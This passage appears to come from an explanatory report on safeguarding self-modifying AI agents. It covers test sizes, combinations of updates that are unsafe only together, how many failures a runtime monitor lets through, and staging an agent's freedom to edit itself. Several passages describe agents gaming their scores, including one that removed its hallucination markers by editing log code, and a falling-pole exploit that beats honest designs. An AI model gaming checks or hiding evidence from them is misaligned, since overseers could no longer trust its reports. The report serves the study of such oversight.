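With a total risk of 5 percent and a 90 percent chance of accepting a 5-point improvement, the first test needs about 9,500 tasks and the hundredth about 20,100. All hundred tests together would need roughly 1.8 million tasks.

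Skipping such tests has a downside too. Wu and colleagues simulated loops that adopted any change that looked better on eight tasks. In one setting, 76.5 percent of the 40-round runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement.

Checking changes separately can also miss problems that arise only when the changes are combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one update that adds Bob to a list of authorised users and another that adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each is safe alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

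Across three benchmarks, 43 pairs of updates were safe separately but unsafe together. In addition, 18 groups of three were unsafe even though every smaller combination was safe. The share of eligible pairs that failed ranged from 1.5 to 18 percent, though the higher figure comes from only 11 pairs. The failures were unsafe actions rather than gaming, and all the experiments used one model, Qwen3-32B.

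Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten versions each of an agent's memory, prompts and tools, there are 1,300 ways to combine versions from two or three of these categories. With twenty versions of each, there are 9,200.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore built a monitor that predicts which versions may interact and checks a combination only when the agent is about to use it. The monitor let through 3 of the 43 failures and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action let through 1 but added 81 to 140 seconds. A method described in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), which selects tests related to each change, took about as long as the monitor but let through 14 failures.

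One possible rule is to require a review whenever an agent's reach expands, for example when it gains network access, permission to write to a results file, or a new range of body sizes. L3M requires tools to declare their permissions, and these declarations could trigger some of the reviews automatically.

Other expansions are harder to recognise, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues admit that they have no precise criterion for what counts as one. Writing a test is ordinary reasoning about code, but running it can work like a new tool because it lets the agent check patches it could not check before. An agent can also game its score without any expansion. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's node 114 removed its hallucination markers by changing log code that it could already edit.

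Developers could widen an agent's freedom in stages, letting it edit only its prompts at first, then its tools and later its whole scaffold. *SafeEvolve* (2026) uses a related restriction, editing one component at a time. It tests the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps a record so that developers can undo the edit. If the agent's behaviour changes, they know which component to examine. Widening freedom in stages would have the same advantage if each stage added only one kind of freedom.

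Staging also lets developers match the size of the test to the current range of designs. By the earlier formula, 14,600 tasks cover every design expressible in 100 free bits, and 28,500 tasks cover 200 bits. Developers would need new held-out tasks at each stage if they used the previous stage's results to decide how far to widen the range.

The absence of visible gaming at one stage is weak evidence that the next stage will be free of it. Suppose developers raise a robot's height limit from 5 metres to 10, then 15, then 25. In the falling-pole example, a robot that walks as intended scores 1 metre per second, and a pole's score is a twentieth of its height in metres. The walker therefore wins the first three stages, but the pole wins the fourth with a score of 1.25. Developers who checked only the winners would have had no warning, even though the best pole's score rose from 0.25 to 0.5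 to 0.75 over the first three stages. Checking videos of the losing designs at each stage could have exposed the exploit before it won.
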